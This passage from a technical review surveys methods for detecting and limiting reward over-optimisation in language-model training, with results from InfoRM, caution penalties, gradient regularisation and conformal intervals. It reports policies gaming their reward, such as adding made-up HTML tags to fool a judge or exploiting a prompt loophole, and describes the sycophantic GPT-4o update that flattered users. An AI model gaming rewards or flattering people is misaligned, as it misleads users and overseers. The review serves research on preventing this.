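Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, tried to remove misleading features from the reward model itself. Their reward model first compresses each response into a short list of numbers, its code, and calculates the reward from the code alone. The network adds random noise to the code, and its training loss has two parts:

loss = Bradley–Terry loss + β · KL(code ‖ standard normal)

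The second part, summed over both responses in a comparison, penalises the network for storing information about them. Storing a detail helps only if it improves the prediction of the label enough to outweigh the penalty. This is called an information bottleneck. It should remove details unrelated to preferences, but there is no reason to expect it to remove a bias that helps predict the labels, such as annotators' liking for length. In practice, though, policies trained with it wrote substantially shorter answers than those trained with an ordinary reward model.

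Miao, Ding and colleagues found in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) that the codes could also reveal over-optimisation. Across four language models and 15 datasets, responses that GPT-4 labelled as reward hacking lay far from the reference policy's responses. They measured this with the Mahalanobis distance, which scales each deviation by the normal variation in that direction. If one number in the code has a standard deviation of 0.1 and another has a standard deviation of 2, a shift of 1 counts as 10 standard deviations in the first and 0.5 in the second. Ordinary straight-line distance did not separate the two groups clearly.

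This gives an alarm during training. If the reference policy's codes follow a normal distribution, their squared distances follow a chi-squared distribution. With 128 numbers in the code, the average squared distance is 128, and only 1% of reference responses exceed about 168. The alarm is the share of the current policy's responses above that threshold. (The researchers also transform the codes and discard outlying reference responses, so the baseline share may not be exactly 1%.) In their runs, the share stayed low early in training and then rose sharply as hacked responses appeared.

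Using this signal to decide when to stop training greatly improved a Llama 2 7B policy trained with an ordinary reward model, and the resulting policy beat one trained with a KL penalty. A developer could therefore train with any reward model and use the bottleneck model only as a monitor. The monitor needs the bottleneck because outliers among an ordinary reward model's features did not reliably correspond to hacked responses.

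The distance can also serve as a penalty on the reward. Miao and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to a form of pessimism if the reward is linear in the code and the preference data come from the reference policy. Their main experiments don't meet the second condition, because the preference data are Anthropic's and the reference policies are Llama, Mistral and Qwen models trained on ShareGPT conversations. The penalty therefore measures distance from the reference policy, as a KL penalty does, rather than from the data used to train the reward model. Unlike a KL penalty, it ignores changes of wording that don't affect the code.

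GPT-4 also judged the quality of the responses. With Qwen2.5 7B on helpfulness prompts, the bottleneck reward model won 71% of comparisons with an ordinary one and lost 13%. On harmlessness prompts, however, an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty beat the bottleneck model alone by 38% to 30%. With the distance penalty added, the bottleneck model won by 34% to 27%.

The study also compared its method with ensembles that used the mean, the uncertainty penalty or the worst score. On helpfulness prompts, the mean resisted over-optimisation best for two of the four language models, and the worst score did slightly better for the other two. As in Eisenstein and colleagues' tests, pessimism gave no consistent benefit over averaging.

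The main weakness is that GPT-4 was used both to judge quality and to identify hacked responses. Its instructions for identifying hacked responses listed severe repetition, needless refusal and straying from the question. The alarm is therefore known to detect obvious failures of these kinds, but it might miss a fluent, relevant answer that is subtly worse.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), three language models scored the same counselling conversations from a policy trained only on a preference reward model. All three judges' scores peaked and then fell, from 3.69 to 3.37, from 3.85 to 3.54 and from 3.90 to 3.36. When the researchers introduced penalties during training, the scores fell by only 0.07 to 0.12. Because all three judges agreed, the decline is unlikely to reflect one judge's quirks, although language models may share a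 bias towards some kinds of bad answer.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

Human judges can also miss the effects of bad incentives. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

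OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the update "focused too much on short-term feedback".

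The new model generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations before release, but none of them specifically measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like it. Such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so this one had much the same bias as the new reward. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

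We can only infer whether a rule based on reward uncertainty would have caught the problem, because OpenAI mentions no such rule and gives no reward scores or uncertainty estimates. It is also unclear whether this was over-optimisation in the strict sense, since OpenAI describes a change in what the training rewarded and does not say that quality first rose and then fell.

An ensemble trained on the thumbs ratings would probably have missed the flattery. ChatGPT's users produce an enormous number of ratings, so separately trained reward models could all have learned, correctly and with confidence, that people tend to approve of agreeable answers. A measure of distance might have done no better, because flattery is common in ordinary text and a flattering answer can be fluent and relevant.

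Comparing the different reward signals looks more promising. Suppose the primary signal gives a flattering answer −1 and the user-feedback signal gives it +3, while an honest answer gets 0.5 from both. The mean favours the flattering answer by 1 to 0.5, but the worst-score rule favours the honest one by 0.5 to −1. The rule would have worked only if the primary signal penalised flattery strongly enough, which OpenAI's account suggests but does not establish. It would also penalise some good answers, because the signals measure different things and often disagree for good reasons. For example, a user may dislike a correct answer or a justified refusal.

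## Tests on tasks with checkable answers

For mathematics problems and similar tasks, a program can compare a model's final answer with the known correct one. The true reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so researchers need neither a gold model nor a judge. The program must first find the answer in the model's output, so researchers usually prompt the model to use a fixed format, such as putting the answer after the marker "####". The program may mark a correct solution as wrong if it doesn't follow the format.

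### Prediction error as a penalty

*From Curiosity to Caution* reverses a reinforcement learning technique for encouraging exploration. In the original technique, a small network learns to predict the output of a fixed network in situations the agent has already met. Its predictions are worse in new situations, so adding the prediction error to the reward leads the agent to explore. The paper's method, called caution, subtracts the error instead.

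The fixed network consists of the first ten layers of the reward model, which turn each response into a list of features h. The researchers sampled the language model's responses to training problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and trained a small predictor to reproduce those features. If p is the prediction for a new response, its uncertainty is

u = ‖p − h‖²

Training the predictor requires prompts but no correct answers or preference labels, and calculating u takes about as much computation as scoring the response. Best-of-N then returns the response with the highest r − λu, where r is the proxy reward and both r and u are rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1. In the experiments, however, λ = 1 means using the penalty alone, so the score actually used was presumably (1 − λ)r − λu.

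The researchers tested this with a 3B Llama model and a small reward model from the OpenAssistant project. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at N = 512, with the highest percentage at any N in brackets. The predictor was trained only on GSM8K. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics problems, and BigBench-Hard covers many kinds of reasoning.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
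|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 71.5 (79.3) | 8.5 (11.5) | 1.7 (17.3) |
| Reward with penalty | 81.1 (82.6) | 10.1 (12.3) | 11.0 (18.5) |
| Penalty alone | 80.3 (81.3) | 11.9 (13.6) | 22.1 (22.9) |

On GSM8K, the penalty raised accuracy by almost 10 points at N = 512, and by about 2 points compared with the reward model at its own best N. Accuracy with the penalty still fell 1.5 points from its peak, although the paper describes it as rising throughout.

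The table also gives a rough upper bound on the accuracy of a single sample. All the rules return the same response at N = 1, and the peaks are taken over a range that includes N = 1, so apart from sampling noise, a single sample's accuracy is at most the lowest peak in each column. The penalty alone was therefore more accurate than a single sample on all three benchmarks. The combined rule was also more accurate on GSM8K, but its 11.0% on BigBench-Hard may be lower than a single sample's accuracy.

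Predictors with the reward model's own architecture had about half the error of simpler ones but gave lower accuracy at N = 512 (78% to 80%, compared with 81% to 82%), probably because they reproduced the features of unusual responses too well to identify those responses as unusual. The choice of features had a larger effect. When the fixed network was random instead of part of the reward model, accuracy at N = 512 never exceeded 75%.

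### What the penalty selects without a reward

Subtracting uncertainty from a reward makes sense if the reward is informative where the uncertainty is low. On BigBench-Hard, the responses with the highest proxy rewards were almost always wrong, and giving the reward any weight seems to have made the results worse. The best λ was apparently 1 on BigBench-Hard and about 0.8 on GSM8K, and a developer could not have known this without correct answers to check against. Even on GSM8K, where combining the reward and the penalty worked best, the combination scored less than 1 point higher than the penalty alone.

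The penalty alone does not directly measure whether an answer is right. Selecting by it favours the response whose features are easiest to predict, usually a typical one. A language model's typical response may be correct more often than its unusual ones. It may also simply be in the right format.

Format may well explain much of the gain. In one of the paper's examples, the response that the reward model ranked first among 1,000 was a long calculation about laundry that reached the wrong answer and left out the "####" marker. The penalty moved it to 996th. On a problem about rodents in a pet shop, the penalty raised a short, correct answer with the marker from 976th to first. The other examples follow the same pattern, so they can't separate the effect of format from that of correctness. The researchers write that most responses to easy problems contain the correct answer but some break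 the format, and that the penalty at least filters those out.

The 1.7% score on BigBench-Hard also suggests that most of the selected responses gave no answer the checker could read. Many of the benchmark's questions have only a few possible answers, so guessing should score far higher. A useful control would be to discard every response in the wrong format and run ordinary best-of-N on the rest. If that did as well as the penalty, a simple text search could replace the predictor on these tasks.

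The caution experiments don't include a comparison with majority voting, which returns the most common answer among the N responses and needs no reward model. *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (2025) points out that majority voting works only where answers can be matched directly, which is possible on these benchmarks. Without this comparison, it is unclear whether a developer with 512 responses to a mathematics problem should use a reward model at all.

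### The theorem behind caution

The theorem in *From Curiosity to Caution* uses an idealised model in which a response's features are normally distributed and the true reward is a weighted sum of some of them. The reward model weights these features correctly but also gives weight to irrelevant ones, so best-of-N partly selects for irrelevant features. If the features are independent and the relevant and irrelevant parts of the score have equal variance, best-of-N achieves 71% of the gain in true reward that it would with a perfect reward model, whatever N is.

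The theorem assumes that the predictor reproduces the relevant features perfectly and has learned nothing about the others. Its error then measures how far the irrelevant features are from their average. Suppose there is one irrelevant feature z, to which the reward model gives a weight of 1, and the penalty is |z|. The penalised score is

true reward + z − |z|

The penalised score equals the true reward when z is positive and is too low by 2|z| when z is negative. Since no score is too high, the selected response is at least as good as the best response with a positive z. About half of all responses have a positive z, so the penalty lowers the true reward of the selected response by no more than halving N would with a perfect reward model. In the general case, the penalised rule approaches 100% of the possible gain as N grows, and its lead over best-of-N increases in proportion to √log N.

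The irrelevant features act like independent noise, which slows the rise of the true reward but doesn't reverse it. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why accuracy fell in the experiments. The assumption about the predictor is also hard to meet, since a real predictor will learn any irrelevant feature that is common in its training data, such as length. The experiments use the squared error, whereas the theorem uses the error itself.

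### InferenceTimePessimism as N grows

Huang and colleagues tested InferenceTimePessimism, a method that caps how much more likely any response can become. They tested it on GSM8K, 512 problems from MATH, and college mathematics and chemistry questions from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. They used language models of 2B to 7B parameters and four reward models. For each problem, they generated about 20,000 responses and repeatedly drew smaller batches from them.

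When β was tuned, accuracy stayed level or rose as N increased in essentially every combination. Very small values of β caused a slight dip, because at low N the algorithm often accepted nothing and fell back on best-of-N. Other values reduced over-optimisation but did not always eliminate it.

The table shows how much each method changed the accuracy of Mistral 7B at N = 8,192, as a percentage of its accuracy with a single sample. A change of +100% means twice as many correct answers.

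| Task and method | 1.4B reward model | 2B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, InferenceTimePessimism | +4% | +25% | +57% | +53% |
| GSM8K, best-of-N | −12% | +22% | +58% | +64% |
| MATH, InferenceTimePessimism | +10% | +46% | +130% | +91% |
| MATH, best-of-N | −20% | +47% | +133% | +102% |

Across four language models, InferenceTimePessimism was ahead in 28 of 44 such comparisons, behind in 15 and tied in one, though many of the differences are within the margin of error. It was ahead in 20 of the 22 comparisons with the two smaller reward models, but in only 8 of the 22 with the two larger ones. With the smallest reward model, best-of-N usually did worse than a single sample.

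These comparisons favour InferenceTimePessimism because they use the best β for it but keep N at 8,192 for best-of-N. Huang and colleagues found that the two methods performed about equally well when N was also well chosen, though they do not count how often each won. In practice, InferenceTimePessimism therefore protects against choosing too large an N, with little or no gain in the best achievable accuracy.

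*From Curiosity to Caution*, which shares an author (Adam Block) with Huang and colleagues' paper, calls their method "overly conservative in practice" because it also restrains good responses that the reward model scores correctly. The results with the larger reward models support this objection. Huang and colleagues show one GSM8K problem on which the 8B reward model gave its highest scores only to correct responses. Best-of-N with enough samples would always solve that problem, so any restraint could only lower accuracy. They acknowledge that their method may be too cautious in such cases.

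The caution researchers also compared their penalty on GSM8K with chi-squared sampling, soft best-of-N and Best-of-Poisson, a variant from Khalaf and colleagues that draws a random number of responses. Accuracy declined least with the penalty, and it was about as stable when the penalty was combined with the other methods. But the comparison used a weak reward model, and caution can help most when the reward model is weak.

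### Step-by-step rewards with a Bayesian belief

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only the finished response. Its score estimates the probability that the language model will reach the correct answer from that point. To get training data, researchers let a model continue from the same step several times and record how many attempts succeed.

*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of error in a reward model's estimate of the success rate, which is how often a model finishes a solution correctly from a given step. The reward model may have too little data, or it may have learned the success rate of a different model. If a strong model succeeds 80% of the time from some step and a weaker one only 50%, a reward model trained on the strong model's attempts will overrate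 that step by 30 percentage points for the weaker one.

BayesianPRM attaches several scoring layers to one shared network and combines their scores in two stages. First, a second, small network estimates how much weight to give each layer on the current step. It learns this from held-out data, by giving more weight to layers whose scores make the observed number of successes more likely. The method then shifts weight towards the lower scores by multiplying each weight by e^(−r/β), where r is that layer's score, and rescaling the weights to add up to 1.

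Suppose three layers score a step 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and three out of four attempts from steps like it succeed. The first stage weights the layers 41%, 48% and 11%, for a weighted average score of 0.69. With β = 0.5, the second stage changes the weights to 25%, 54% and 21%, which lowers the score to 0.61.

The second stage uses the same reweighting as the adversary of Hahami and colleagues. This reweighting can't correct an error that all the layers share, and a mismatch between models tends to affect every layer in the same direction.

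The test used InternVL3, an 8B model that reads images as well as text, on four benchmarks of visual reasoning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with 16 samples:

| Selection by | MathVision | MathVerse | MathVista | MMStar | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model without selection | 29.9 | 45.1 | 65.9 | 66.3 | 51.8 |
| Majority voting | 33.2 | 47.5 | 68.0 | 68.6 | 54.3 |
| Standard process reward model | 32.6 | 50.8 | 69.0 | 67.5 | 55.0 |
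| BayesianPRM | 35.9 | 51.4 | 69.4 | 69.3 | 56.5 |

The standard reward model beat majority voting by less than 1 point on average and lost to it on two benchmarks. BayesianPRM beat both on all four benchmarks, although some of its leads were no larger than the variation between training runs. Removing either of its stages lowered the average by less than 1 point. The step scores improved more clearly, with a 24% drop in a measure of error that focuses on overestimation.

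The results show that better reward estimates improve ordinary selection. They do not test whether BayesianPRM prevents a decline at large N, because sixteen samples allow only about 1.8 nats of optimisation.

### Gradient regularisation

Two training methods from 2026 try to keep the policy where the reward is reliable without estimating any response's uncertainty. The first comes from Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They argue that hacked policies often sit on sharp peaks of the proxy reward, where a small change in the model's weights would lose much of the score. Their method maximises

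average proxy reward − γ · ‖g‖²

where g is the gradient of the average proxy reward with respect to the model's weights, and γ sets the strength of the penalty.

The gradient is zero at the top of any peak, but training keeps moving the weights. At the same distance from the top, a peak with ten times the curvature has a gradient ten times as large and so a penalty 100 times as large. This makes it harder for training to settle on a narrow peak than on a broad one. To estimate the effect of the penalty, the method moves the weights slightly along the gradient, calculates the gradient again and compares the two. In one experiment, this increased the time for a weight update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds it took to generate the responses.

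The theoretical argument is that similar responses should have similar true rewards, so if two of them have very different proxy rewards, at least one score must be wrong. Ackermann and colleagues prove a version of this for continuous actions. They acknowledge that the assumption is doubtful for mathematics, where changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong. They also warn that a policy can settle on a broad peak that is wrong, and that gradient regularisation might encourage this.

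In the main test, Qwen2.5 models with 0.5B and 1.5B parameters learned to solve GSM8K problems. The reward came either from a program that checked the answer and its format, or from a 1.5B language model that saw the correct answer and scored the response from 1 to 5. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved after training:

| Method | Program, 0.5B | Program, 1.5B | Model as judge, 0.5B | Model as judge, 1.5B |
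|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No regularisation | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

The 1.5B policy trained against the judge without regularisation severely over-optimised. Unregularised policies learned to produce extra brackets and made-up HTML tags that raised the judge's scores. In the 0.5B run, the gradient grew as the hacking began, so this growth could serve as a warning during training.

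Gradient regularisation did best in every column, but the quality of the reward mattered more. Policies trained with regularisation against the judge solved fewer problems than policies trained without it against the program.

On the harder MATH problems, with a program checking the answers, training with gradient regularisation raised the 1.5B model's accuracy from 46.3% to 57.6%, while training without it raised accuracy to 54.8%. After the first 250 steps, accuracy on the hardest fifth of problem categories fell from 15.2% to 14.3% without regularisation and rose from 15.4% to 16.2% with it. Ackermann and colleagues call the decline a form of reward hacking, but "unstable training" may be a better description because the program rewarded correct answers.

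Gradient regularisation also helped with open-ended instructions and a learned reward model. As judged by GPT-4.1 Nano, a 3B policy beat the reference responses 59.2% of the time with gradient regularisation, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 44.2% with neither. GPT-4.1 Nano had also supplied the preference labels, so these win rates can't be used to detect errors in its judgement.

### Projection onto trusted directions

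Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restrict the direction of each update instead. They first train the model briefly on clean data with ordinary supervised learning and record how each weight matrix changes. They then use singular value decomposition to split that change into separate directions and measure the size of each, keeping the K largest as trusted directions. During reinforcement learning, they remove every part of the gradient outside these directions and weight the rest by the directions' relative sizes.

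For example, suppose K = 2 and the two directions have sizes of 3 and 1, which gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If a gradient has a component of 4 along each of them and 10 along some other direction, the update uses components of 3, 1 and 0.

The test gave a 3B Qwen model mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompt, which let it earn the reward without solving the problem. The true reward is its performance on held-out problems without the loophole:

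| Method | Highest true reward | After one pass over the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Trusted directions, K = 1 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Trusted directions, K = 5 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Trusted directions, K = 10 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

Gradient regularisation delayed the collapse but did not prevent it, possibly because a loophole in the prompt is the kind of broad but wrong peak that Ackermann and colleagues warned about. If the loophole works every time, small changes to the weights won't affect the reward much. The strange brackets that fooled the judge may have been a more fragile trick. The settings may also have been unsuitable, since Ackermann and colleagues searched for the best penalty strength in their instruction-following tests, whereas a different group ran this test.

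Projection may not work for as long as the table suggests. Deng and colleagues report that training with K = 5 and K = 10 avoided the loophole until about step 200. If their batch size counts individual responses, two passes over the data take about 190 steps, so the table would stop just before that point. Only K = 1 kept the proxy reward below the level typical of hacking for all 400 steps. Deng and colleagues call the study preliminary.

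Unlike gradient regularisation, projection requires training examples known to be free of the loophole. A developer who knows where the loophole is could remove it instead, so projection is more useful when a small clean dataset is available and the large one may contain undiscovered loopholes. It would then matter whether directions learned from the clean examples still let the model learn the rest of the task, and tests on a single mathematics dataset can't show that.

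## Do the uncertainty estimates find the reward model's errors?

A rule that avoids uncertain rewards helps only if the uncertainty estimates are high where the reward model is wrong. A better final policy is only indirect evidence of this, because averaging several scores, stopping early or filtering out badly formatted answers can also improve a policy. A few studies have compared the uncertainty estimates with the reward model's errors.

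### An early negative result for ensembles

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), Gleave and Irving trained ensembles of reward models on OpenAI's comparisons of Reddit summaries. Every member of an ensemble started from the same pretrained language model, which had between 117 million and 1.3 billion parameters, but had its own randomly initialised final layer. To make the members differ more, Gleave and Irving trained each one on a random half of the comparisons and gave those comparisons double weight.

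The first test used active learning, in which the ensemble's uncertainty determines which comparisons people label next. If disagreement shows where the reward models are unreliable, labelling the comparisons they disagree on should improve their accuracy more than labelling random ones. Gleave and Irving used the ensemble to choose 4,096 comparisons, each from 16 random candidates. Choosing the candidate with the most disagreement gave no significant gain in accuracy over choosing at random, and neither did two other selection rules.

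Active learning can fail for other reasons, for example if all the comparisons are about equally informative. Gleave and Irving therefore measured the errors directly in a second experiment. They trained one reward model, the oracle, on the full dataset and drew new labels from its predicted probabilities, so they knew the true probability of each label. They then trained ensembles on some of these labels and calculated how far each ensemble's predictions were from the true probabilities. The rank correlation between this error and the ensemble's disagreement was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42, the best result in the study. By their calculation, disagreement explained at most 13% of the variation in error.

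A correlation this low doesn't prove the estimates are poor, because uncertainty predicts only the typical size of an error. Suppose errors have a standard deviation of 1 on half the comparisons and 2 on the other half, and the estimate identifies the two halves perfectly. Many errors in the uncertain half will be small by chance, so the rank correlation is only about 0.35. Dropping the uncertain half would still cut the average error size by a third. In the experiment, though, the correlation rose as the ensemble grew, which suggests that small ensembles measure disagreement imprecisely. Gleave and Irving speculate that thousands of members might be enough.

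Gleave and Irving's main explanation is that the ensemble members were too similar. Fine-tuning works well with little data because the network stays close to its pretrained state, but this also keeps members that start from the same pretrained network close to one another. Training them on different halves of the data made no significant difference. Gleave and Irving suggested pretraining several language models separately. When Eisenstein and colleagues later did this, their reward models disagreed more and their ensembles worked better.

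### Calibration and the detection of rare errors

The same ensembles were well calibrated. When they gave a summary an 80% chance of being preferred, people preferred it roughly 80% of the time. This is compatible with the weak correlation, because calibration is a property of averages. A reward model that is right 65% of the time, and always gives the summary it scores higher a 65% chance, is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities contain no information about which 35% of its choices are wrong.

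The errors that matter for over-optimisation may also be too rare to affect an average. If one response in 1,000 gets a very high but undeserved score, a random test set of 1,000 responses would contain about one such response, which would barely change any measure of calibration. Best-of-1,000 sampling would usually return such a response. An uncertainty rule prevents this only if these responses have high uncertainty, which a test on ordinary responses can't establish.

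Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, bound how much an ensemble overrates the response it selects. They assume that the errors of the average score are light-tailed and average zero for each prompt. With K candidates, the selected response is then overrated by at most

√(2v · log K)

on average, where v is a measure of the errors' variance. With v = 1, the bound is 2.4 at K = 16 and 3.7 at K = 1,000. An ensemble that is right on average can therefore overrate the responses it selects by several standard deviations.

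Afrin and Shihab also prove that scores alone cannot reveal an error that every judge shares, so a test of uncertainty needs an outside measure of quality. (In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy learned wrong reasoning that most of an ensemble's evaluators endorsed.) If the outside measure is noisy, the noise cannot be told apart from a shared error. Afrin and Shihab suggest using two measures whose errors are independent, such as a program that checks answers and a separate judge.

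Tests on optimised responses are more informative about over-optimisation than tests on ordinary responses, but they are less common. Dai and colleagues came close to such a test when they checked their measure of unsupported text on responses from PPO runs.

### Comparing four estimators

*RewardUQ* compares four common ways to estimate epistemic uncertainty:

- Twenty small scoring networks on top of one frozen language model.
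- Eight LoRA adapters, each with its own scoring layer.
- A model trained with DPO that randomly switches off some of its final features. Twenty random patterns give 20 rewards for the same response.
- One linear scoring layer with a Laplace approximation.

Each method produces a reward r and an uncertainty u, and these give an interval r ± cu. The researchers set c to 2 for the scoring networks and the DPO model, and to 0.5 for the linear layer. They call a prediction confident if the two responses' intervals don't overlap. This is a strict test. If both rewards have an uncertainty of 1 and c = 2, they must differ by more than 4, even though two standard deviations of their difference would be only 2.8 if the errors were independent.

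To rank the methods, the researchers count the correct predictions T and the wrong ones F, and how many of each are confident (CT and CF). The ranking score is

CT / (T + 0.2F) − CF / (F + 0.2T)

Suppose a reward model gets 75 of 100 comparisons right, and its predictions are confident for 40 of those 75 and for 5 of the 25 it gets wrong. Its ranking score is 40/80 − 5/40 = 0.375. If the same model reported no uncertainty, every prediction would count as confident and the score would still be 0.31. A model with 85% accuracy and no uncertainty would score 0.50. The ranking score therefore gives a lot of credit for accuracy, and a high score doesn't show that a method's uncertainty estimates identify its errors. The researchers acknowledge that the formula involves trade-offs, and they required reasonable calibration before using the score to choose each method's settings.

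The researchers trained the methods on three preference datasets of 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons each and tested them on RewardBench. The linear layer scored highest in most settings but scored below the small scoring networks on one of the three datasets. The starting network and its size mattered more than the method. Starting from a network already trained on 26 million comparisons gave better results than starting from a general language model, especially for the two methods that keep the network frozen. The gains from increasing model size shrank as models grew, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

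The advice to start from a good reward model is hard to reconcile with Gleave and Irving's explanation. If every member of an ensemble uses the same frozen features, an error in those features affects them all. A benchmark of ordinary responses may show the benefit of better features but not the errors the members share.

The researchers left out RLHF training because its many settings would make it hard to tell whether a result came from the uncertainty estimates. That is sensible for comparing estimators, but RewardBench's responses did not come from a search for high scores from these reward models, so the method that ranks first there may not be the best at limiting over-optimisation.

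### Intervals with a stated coverage

Conformal prediction uses a model's errors on held-out data to build intervals that contain the true value with a chosen probability. In the simplest version, a developer takes 99 held-out responses with known ratings, sorts the reward model's errors on them by size, and sets the interval for each new response to its score plus or minus the 90th smallest error. If the new response comes from the same distribution as the 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so there is a 90% chance that it is one of the 90 smallest and the interval contains the true rating. The guarantee holds even for a poor reward model, but its intervals will be wide.

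This version gives every response an interval of the same width, so it can't help decide which scores to trust. Pan and colleagues vary the width by training a network to predict quantiles of the rating that people would give. For the 90th percentile, the loss per point of error is nine times as large when the prediction is too low as when it is too high, so the loss is smallest when 10% of ratings lie above the prediction.

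The predicted quantiles form the edges of ten bands, each of which should contain 10% of the ratings. For each held-out response, Pan and colleagues count how many neighbouring bands they need to include its actual rating, always using the narrowest run with a given number of bands. If the 90th smallest count among 99 held-out responses is 8, the interval for any new response is its narrowest run of eight bands. The interval is wide where the predicted quantiles are far apart.

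The 90% coverage is an average over responses, so the intervals could cover 95% of ratings for nine tenths of the responses and only 45% for the strangest tenth. Pan and colleagues prove that coverage approaches 90% for almost every individual response as data accumulate, but only if the predicted quantiles converge to the true ones. That assumption fails if the network confidently overrates strange responses. The width of an interval also reflects disagreement between raters, not just the reward model's epistemic uncertainty.

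For the weighting in GRPO, Pan and colleagues convert the width of a 90% interval into a noise variance:

noise variance = (width / 1.645)²

This seems to be a mistake, because a 90% interval for a normal distribution extends 1.645 standard deviations on each side. The formula should use half the width, and using the full width makes the noise variance four times too large. Suppose that real differences within a group have a variance of 3 and the noise has a variance of 1. The total variance of the rewards is about 4, and the formula attributes all of it to noise. Every advantage falls to nearly zero, so the policy learns almost nothing from the group, even though most of the variance is real.

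In the experiments, each method ranks the test responses by uncertainty, and the table gives the mean squared error on the more certain half:

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random half | 0.611 | 1.481 | 0.173 |
| Ensemble | 0.433 | 0.473 | 0.110 |
| Best of the other methods | 0.396 | 0.403 | 0.042 |
| Pan and colleagues | 0.387 | 0.383 | 0.013 |

Nearly every method beat a random half, in line with Lou and colleagues' earlier finding that less uncertain predictions are more reliable. The paper's method had only a small lead over the best alternative, except on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety ratings. Some of that lead could come from better reward predictions rather than better uncertainty estimates, because the methods train their predictors differently. The main results don't include each method's error on all the test responses, which would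 help separate the two, or how often the intervals contained the actual ratings. According to the abstract, the method reduces reward hacking, but the experiments include no GRPO training.

### Why the coverage can lapse during training

The ranking argument behind conformal prediction holds only if new responses come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, and optimisation changes that distribution. Suppose a developer calibrates 90% intervals on the reference policy's responses, and the 10% that the intervals miss have the highest proxy rewards. Best-of-16 returns one of these missed responses 81% of the time, so coverage falls from 90% to 19%. Liu and colleagues compare the problem to selective inference, in which an analyst uses the same data to choose a question and to answer it.

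*C-GRPO* (Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) gives a general limit on the loss of coverage, which is at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions. This distance is the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions assign to any set of responses. For best-of-N, it is 0.47 at N = 4, 0.78 at N = 16 and 0.92 at N = 64, calculated from the ranks used earlier to derive the KL formula. A 90% guarantee therefore drops to 43% at N = 4, 12% at N = 16 and nothing at N = 64. These are worst cases, and actual coverage may be much higher, but a developer could no longer rely on the 90% figure.

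Errors may also become one-sided. Qiao and colleagues found that their process reward model overestimated a weaker model's chance of success even more on out-of-distribution problems. An interval calibrated on familiar problems would then be too narrow and centred too high.

One remedy is to reweight the held-out responses by how much more likely each has become under the new policy. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that these likelihood ratios are hard to evaluate, particularly in high-dimensional spaces. For long answers, a few held-out responses would probably get nearly all the weight. Reweighting also gives no information about kinds of response missing from the held-out set.

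The other remedy is to recalibrate during training. Fayyazi and colleagues do this, though their aim is to decide how many responses GRPO should draw for each prompt. They regularly sample new answers from the current policy and recalculate their thresholds, which they can do automatically because a program checks the answers. With a learned reward, a developer would have to pay for new human ratings each time, and the guarantee would start to weaken again with the next update. Pan and colleagues calibrate once, before training. They acknowledge that a large shift may make the intervals less reliable, and leave recalibration to future work.

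### Closer to the data but less certain

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that keeping a policy close to familiar responses increased reward uncertainty, the opposite of what we would expect if uncertainty comes from unfamiliar responses. They trained a 14B Qwen3 model on general preference data with DPO, using three values of β, the coefficient that keeps the policy close to its reference. They then trained each version further on GSM8K problems. The reward was the average score of three 1.7B reward models trained on the same preference data, and the true reward was the share of correct answers.

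To measure over-optimisation, they divided the proxy reward and the accuracy by their starting values, then subtracted the scaled accuracy from the scaled proxy reward at each training step. They summed only the positive differences.

| β in DPO | Distance from the reward data | Ensemble uncertainty | Accumulated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | about 0.175 | 1.80 | 31.1 |
| 1.00 | in between | 2.03 | 43.0 |
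| 2.38 | about 0.163 | 2.09 | 145.8 |

The most conservative policy was closest to the reward models' training data, but it had the highest uncertainty and the largest accumulated gap. Sahoo and colleagues conclude that conservative training can make later reward hacking worse.

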